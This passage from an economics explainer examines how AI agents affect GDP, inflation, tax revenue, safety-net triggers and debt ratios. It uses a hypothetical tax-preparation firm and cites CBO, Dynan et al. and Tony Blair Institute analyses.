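|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The part of GDP that comes from making AI | What computers would produce as a separate economy |
| Pay of people who make AI | Included | Subtracted |
| AI that users don't pay for | Left out, unless accountants estimate a value | Counted as if sold |
| Where it records production | In the country that receives the payment | Where the computers use electricity |
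| Jobs in making AI | Yes | No |
| Data it needs | Firms' sales, costs and payrolls | Electricity use, chip rents and benchmark prices |

A reader who wants to know how many people make AI, or what share of GDP it provides, needs the satellite account. AI GDP is better for seeing how quickly the capacity to do work with computers is growing. Korinek and McKelvey hope AI GDP will give an early signal if AI becomes a close substitute for people and its prices stop falling, because growth that falling prices now hide could then suddenly appear in ordinary GDP.

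A satellite account also takes a statistical office years to build, while two economists produced AI GDP from public data and a few bold assumptions. Countries took decades to start counting research as investment after this was first proposed, so Korinek and McKelvey, in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, urge statistical agencies to begin AI satellite accounts now. Their nominal estimates of computing could go into such an account without the island. That seems a better use for them than a second GDP whose growth rate depends so heavily on one price index.

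However, neither account would show much about the tax firm. The firm sells tax returns and makes no AI, so neither would include its $1 million of sales or its loss of six preparers. Both accounts would show the same figures if the firm had rented the same agents and kept all ten staff.

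## How would wrong figures distort policy?

Governments and central banks will keep using GDP, inflation and unemployment figures to make decisions, whether or not statisticians add an account for AI. Errors in either direction can do harm. A government that overestimates the gains from agents may plan to spend money that never arrives, and a central bank that underestimates them may keep interest rates too high.

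### Budgets

In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for the US Congress, added a small productivity gain from AI to its baseline. CBO (2026) expects growth from wider use of generative AI to offset some of the drag from a slow-growing labor force. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) puts CBO's gain at 0.1 percentage points a year of total factor productivity growth in nonfarm businesses over the coming decade. The paper calculates that an extra 0.5 points a year would make GDP about 5% larger after ten years, so 0.1 points should make it about 1% larger.

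Philip Luck's analysis for CSIS gives a much larger sum, about $2.2 trillion of extra federal borrowing over a decade if recent productivity gains prove temporary. Luck starts from the CBO's estimate that a lasting change of 0.1 points in productivity growth moves the ten-year deficit by roughly $300 billion, which is about what it would cost if only the AI adjustment turned out to be wrong. At that rate, $2.2 trillion corresponds to a loss of about 0.7 points a year, Luck's estimate of how much of the pickup since 2022 came from slower growth in hours. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* projects deficits of $24.4 trillion for 2027–2036, so the AI adjustment affects about 1% of the total and Luck's full reversal about 9%.

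The $2.2 trillion estimate also depends on the CBO expecting the whole pickup to last. In CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026), GDP grows 1.8% a year after 2026 while payrolls grow only about 0.3%, so output per job grows about 1.5%. That falls between Luck's growth rates for output per hour at nonfarm businesses, which are 1.3% before the pandemic and 2.4% since 2022. The measures are not strictly comparable, because productivity usually grows faster in nonfarm businesses than in the whole economy. Still, the CBO seems to expect a good part of the pickup to last, but not all of it.

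No official figure can yet confirm an effect as small as 0.1 points. The annual recount of American jobs changed estimated productivity growth for 2024 by twice that much. This uncertainty leaves room for optimistic growth forecasts. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) assumes that GDP will grow 3.0% a year over the budget window, which would make the economy about 12% larger after ten years than the CBO's 1.8% would. By the CBO's rule of thumb, the faster growth would reduce borrowing by very roughly $3.6 trillion. AI is only one possible reason for expecting faster growth, but a few quarters of strong productivity figures would make the higher assumption easier to defend, even if later revisions erased the gains.

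The CBO may also be too cautious. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director who co-wrote the fiscal policy paper, told the news service The Center Square that a forecast today should include a bigger boost from AI, but that nobody can know the real number. If the boost is bigger than the CBO forecasts, Congress could cut programs or raise taxes more than it needs to.

Faster growth would not fix the budget automatically, though. In the Dynan paper, an extra 0.5 points of TFP growth lowers projected federal debt after 30 years by 39 points, from 175% of GDP to 136%. About 30 of those points come from spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from extra revenue. Social Security benefits, for example, rise with prices once a person has retired, so they fall behind when wages grow faster. If Congress kept programs in line with incomes, as it mostly has in the past, much of the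 improvement would disappear.

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* A once-in-a-generation productivity gain could cut annual deficits from about 6% of GDP to 2%, but effects particular to AI could offset more than half of that improvement. These include more spending on income support, higher interest costs and more years of pension payments as people live longer.

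### Interest rates

Central banks look at inflation and at the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without pushing up inflation. Nobody can observe that second amount, called potential output, so central banks estimate it partly from past growth. A simple rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 turns the two figures into an interest rate:

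interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

Suppose an economy starts with no output gap, and agents then raise both actual and potential output by 3% in a year. Total spending rises 5%, so inflation is 2%, and the rule gives an interest rate of 4%. Now suppose the price indexes miss some of the price falls that agents cause, so measured inflation is 3%. Measured real growth is then 2%.

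| Percent | Inflation | Output growth | Potential growth | Output gap | Rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Inflation too high, old estimate of potential | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Inflation too high, correct estimate of potential | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 5.0 |
| Correct inflation, old estimate of potential | 2 | 3 | 2 | +1 | 4.5 |

All three errors make the interest rate too high. In the second row, the central bank sees no output gap because the same error lowers its figures for both actual and potential growth. In the last row, the statistics are right, but the bank still raises rates because it mistakes a gain in efficiency for a boom in demand.

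A central bank could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If potential output grew by 2% and actual output by 3%, the economy would be overheating and the rate should be 4.5%. A central bank that attributed the extra growth to agents would choose 4.0%, and inflation would rise. This could happen if Luck is right that the recent American figures reflect firms letting surplus staff go, because that kind of gain ends once the surplus is gone.

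Any error that agents now cause in measured inflation is probably much smaller than one point, because mistakes about what firms pay for agents mostly cancel out within a country. An error of 0.1 points would change the interest rate under the rule by 0.15 points, less than the quarter-point steps central banks usually take.

The first 2 in the formula stands for the interest rate, after inflation, that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. According to Dynan and colleagues, the CBO expects faster TFP growth to raise interest rates by about the same amount. If agents raised both growth and this rate by one point, the correct answer in the first row of the table would be 5%. So even if AI works as well as its supporters hope, it is a weak argument for lower rates.

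That argument has been prominent in 2026. Before Kevin Warsh became chair of the Federal Reserve, he argued that AI could become a powerful force against inflation, according to *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet* (Schmedders, 2026). At a Federal Reserve conference in San Francisco on November 16, he said that AI could keep growth well above its long-run average by speeding up innovation. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that he also described the risks of widespread job loss and a fall in stock prices, but did not mention inflation. Many of his colleagues blame data center construction for faster price rises, and many had signaled support for raising interest rates again.

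Both sides could be right, because they are describing different periods. *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (Levin, 2026) calls Warsh's view a long-run bet, made while AI is adding to inflation. Companies have to buy the chips and electricity before agents can make anything cheaper. Technology executives at the conference described major productivity gains, according to *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026). Their accounts are useful for spotting changes early, but the executives sell or invest in the technology, and a gain at one company is weak evidence of a rise in national potential output.

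Brookings argues that its proposed index of AI use would help show whether productivity gains come from technology or weak demand. If productivity jumped in an industry where AI use was also rising, the gain would probably come from technology. This evidence would be useful but limited, because an industry can cut surplus staff and start using agents in the same year, and the index could not separate the two effects.

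### Taxes

When the tax firm switches to a domestic provider's agents and keeps its price, GDP stays at $1 million. A finance ministry that watched only GDP would expect the same revenue as before. Suppose payroll taxes take 15% of wages, income tax another 10%, and taxes on surplus 15%, and, for simplicity, that all of the provider's income is surplus.

| Thousands of dollars | Before agents | With agents |
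|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Payroll tax | 120 | 48 |
| Income tax on wages | 80 | 32 |
| Tax on surplus | 30 | 102 |
| Total tax | 230 | 182 |

Revenue falls by 21%. The result depends heavily on the last rate, 15%, which comes from Dynan and colleagues. They estimate that new investments that only just cover their costs face a tax rate of about 10%, while existing assets and unusually high profits face about 28%. They assume that AI's income is split evenly between the two, which gives 19%, and lower this to 15% to allow for evasion. If all of the surplus at the tax firm and its provider faced the 28% rate, total tax would be about $270,000 instead of $256,000. The national accounts put both kinds of income into operating surplus, so a finance ministry can't use them to work out how much of each kind there is.

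Payroll tax falls by 60% either way. In the United States, this tax pays for most of Social Security, so the pension system could run short of money even if total revenue held up.

The CBO's baseline includes AI's effect on productivity but hardly any shift away from wages. In it, wages and salaries fall from 42.3% of GDP in 2025 to 42.1% in the early 2030s, and domestic corporate profits from 11.3% to 10.0%. American GDP is about $32 trillion, so if 1% of it moved from wages to surplus, and surplus faced a tax rate 10 points lower, the government would lose about $32 billion a year in tax revenue, roughly as much as if the AI productivity gain failed to appear. Forecasters therefore need to get the division of income right as well as its growth.

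In the most extreme of Dynan and colleagues' four scenarios, TFP grows an extra percentage point a year and all the additional income goes to owners of capital. After 30 years, federal debt is lower by 49% of GDP. With the same growth, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP if workers in the top fifth of earners shared the additional income.

Governments could tax AI directly to make up the difference. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, examine taxes on robots, computing and tokens. They also argue that taxing what people consume might no longer raise enough once autonomous systems produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources. Any of these taxes needs a base that officials can measure. The table uses the example's earlier figures to show what it would take to recover the tax firm's missing $48,000 from each of four possible bases.

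| What the government taxes | Amount | Tax needed | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' fee | $60,000 | 80% | Disappears if the agent comes free with other software |
| Tokens | 10 billion | $4.80 per million | Halves if a new model needs half as many |
| The provider's computing | $40,000 | 120% | May take place abroad |
| Jobs replaced | 6 | $8,000 each | No record of which jobs agents replaced |

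Rates this high would probably drive firms to whichever kind of agent the tax missed, such as a free model run on their own computers. Officials would also struggle to forecast the revenue. Depending on the markup, Korinek and McKelvey's figure for AI services in 2025 could range from about $110 billion to $219 billion. A 10% tax might therefore raise anywhere from about $11 billion to $22 billion, before anyone changed their behavior to avoid it.

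### Safety nets

Unemployment insurance in the United States generally pays about half of a person's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. It covers layoffs whatever their cause, so it is easy to apply to people whom agents replace. Wrong figures become a risk when governments use the unemployment rate to decide whether to extend benefits, as American states do in recessions.

Suppose the government extends unemployment benefits when the unemployment rate reaches 5.5%. In the town with a labor force of 1,000 and 50 unemployed, if all six preparers look for work, the rate is 5.6% and everyone out of work gets extended benefits. If three of them give up looking, the rate is 5.3% and nobody does. If the firm cuts everyone's hours instead of laying off the six, the rate stays at 5.0%.

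At a national scale, the unemployment rate could miss most of the people affected. In Dynan and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI reduces the number of workers by 6%, but the unemployment rate rises only 2 points because the rest leave the labor force. A trigger for extended benefits based on the share of adults in work, or on total hours per adult, would count more of them. Officials would need to adjust it for an aging population, and it might extend benefits when students simply stayed longer in college.

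Programs that depend on the cause of a job loss need statistics on those causes, which barely exist. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which lapsed for people who lost jobs after June 2022, helped workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. For those aged 50 and over, it included wage insurance, which paid half the difference between the old wage and a lower new one for up to two years. An older preparer who went from an $80,000 job to a $50,000 one would get $15,000 a year from a similar program, before any cap. But if the program covered only jobs lost to AI, the preparer would have to prove that AI caused the loss, and so would the staff of the rival firm that lost its clients.

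Elmendorf thinks attempts to establish why people lost their jobs have been mostly unsuccessful and are "not very relevant", and would help everyone who lost a job for reasons outside their control. Dynan and colleagues suggest a middle course based on things officials can observe, such as mass layoffs, falling employment in an occupation, or a large drop in pay at the next job. This middle course seems better because it would still work if the estimates of AI's effect were badly wrong.

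Price errors also affect people directly, because many benefits rise with inflation. *Better Statistics, Better Government* (2026), a report from the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, cites an ONS finding that using supermarket checkout data would have lowered measured inflation by at least 0.03 percentage points a year. On about £263 billion of pensions and benefits, that overstatement costs at least £78 million a year. If agents made services cheaper and price indexes missed the change, overstating inflation by ten times as much, the cost would be nearly £800 million in the first year and would compound to about £8 billion a year after a decade.

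Overstating the fall in AI prices would hurt pensioners. If statisticians used benchmark scores to record a huge fall in the price of AI services, measured inflation would drop, and pensions linked to it would rise more slowly, even for pensioners who use no AI and spend most of their money on food and heating.

### Rules that depend on GDP

EU rules use 60% of GDP as a reference value for government debt. Errors in the deflator don't affect the debt-to-GDP ratio, because debt and GDP are both measured at current prices. But the ratio does depend on how accountants classify agents and on who supplies them. Suppose the tax firm's economy has $600,000 of government debt.

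| Situation | GDP | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Before agents | $1,000,000 | 60% |
| Rented from a domestic provider, price stays $200 | $1,000,000 | 60% |
| One-year license from the same provider | $1,060,000 | 57% |
| Rented from a foreign provider, price stays $200 | $940,000 | 64% |
| Rented from a domestic provider, price falls to $116 | $580,000 | 103% |

The second and third rows differ only in accounting, yet the country looks safer under one contract than the other. In the last row, however, nominal incomes fall while the debt stays fixed in dollars, which makes it harder to repay. A government should therefore take the jump to 103% seriously, at least until the six preparers find other work.

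Contributions to the EU budget raise a similar problem, because members pay much of them in proportion to GNI, which still includes depreciation of foreign-owned servers and models. Ireland's GNI in 2015 was about €34 billion higher than its modified GNI. At a contribution rate of, say, 0.7%, Ireland would pay about €240 million a year on that difference, which was mostly income its residents never received. A country that attracted a large vendor of AI agents could face the same charge.

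### The case for leaving headline figures alone

Even Korinek and McKelvey, who propose the most radical new measure, think standard accounts are adequate for now. This supports caution, as does the fact that the errors agents cause now are probably smaller than the ordinary errors in the statistics. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the first official estimates of British GDP since 2007 imply average growth of 0.76% a year, while the revised figures show 1.34%. That gap is almost six times the CBO's whole adjustment for AI.

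Quickly changing the methods behind headline figures could also make growth hard to compare over time and between countries. If the United States adopted a price index next year that showed AI prices falling steeply, its measured growth would speed up. Economists would then have to work out how much of the acceleration came from agents and how much from the new index, and no other country would have comparable figures. Statisticians would probably also have to revise the index soon afterwards, since estimates of the fall in AI prices run from 7% to 94% a year.

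Wrong figures could also weaken trust in official statistics. The Tony Blair Institute warns that when official figures lose credibility, partial or politically loaded numbers take their place. An index that raised measured growth while people were losing their jobs would be an obvious target for critics, particularly if a government cited it to justify lower interest rates or more borrowing.

These are good reasons to keep GDP, inflation and unemployment on their current definitions for now, but not to put off collecting data. An agency that waits until agents do a tenth of the work will have no figures for the period before that. Agencies can publish experimental series beside the official ones for years without confusing anyone.

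Money and staff limit what statistical offices can measure. The ONS's funding has been roughly flat in real terms since 2020, and the response rate to the survey behind British poverty figures has dropped from 50% to 30% since the pandemic. By one estimate that the Tony Blair Institute cites, the survey misses some benefit income and may therefore overstate child poverty by around 25% and pensioner poverty by around 40%. The case for measuring tokens before fixing this survey is weak. Independent reviews have also blamed weak priorities and outdated processes at the ONS, so a larger budget would solve only part of the problem.

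The institute nevertheless worries that an agency that only repairs old series will be unprepared for what comes next, and wants a permanent tracker of AI's adoption and effects. It also suggests savings on the census that could help pay for one. The 2021 census in England and Wales cost the ONS £539 million, and the institute estimates that using administrative records instead could cut that by more than 90%. But the next census is in 2031, and the ONS needs data on agents well before then.

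Luck describes the US federal statistical system as deteriorating and supports the AI DATA Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would widen data collection and require an annual report on AI and the labor force. Luck argues that better statistics cost almost nothing compared with a forecasting error of trillions of dollars. This overstates the benefit, because much of that error concerns the future, which no survey can measure. The argument still holds up reasonably well with the smaller sum of $300 billion, since Congress could at least learn sooner from better data that the gain was not arriving.
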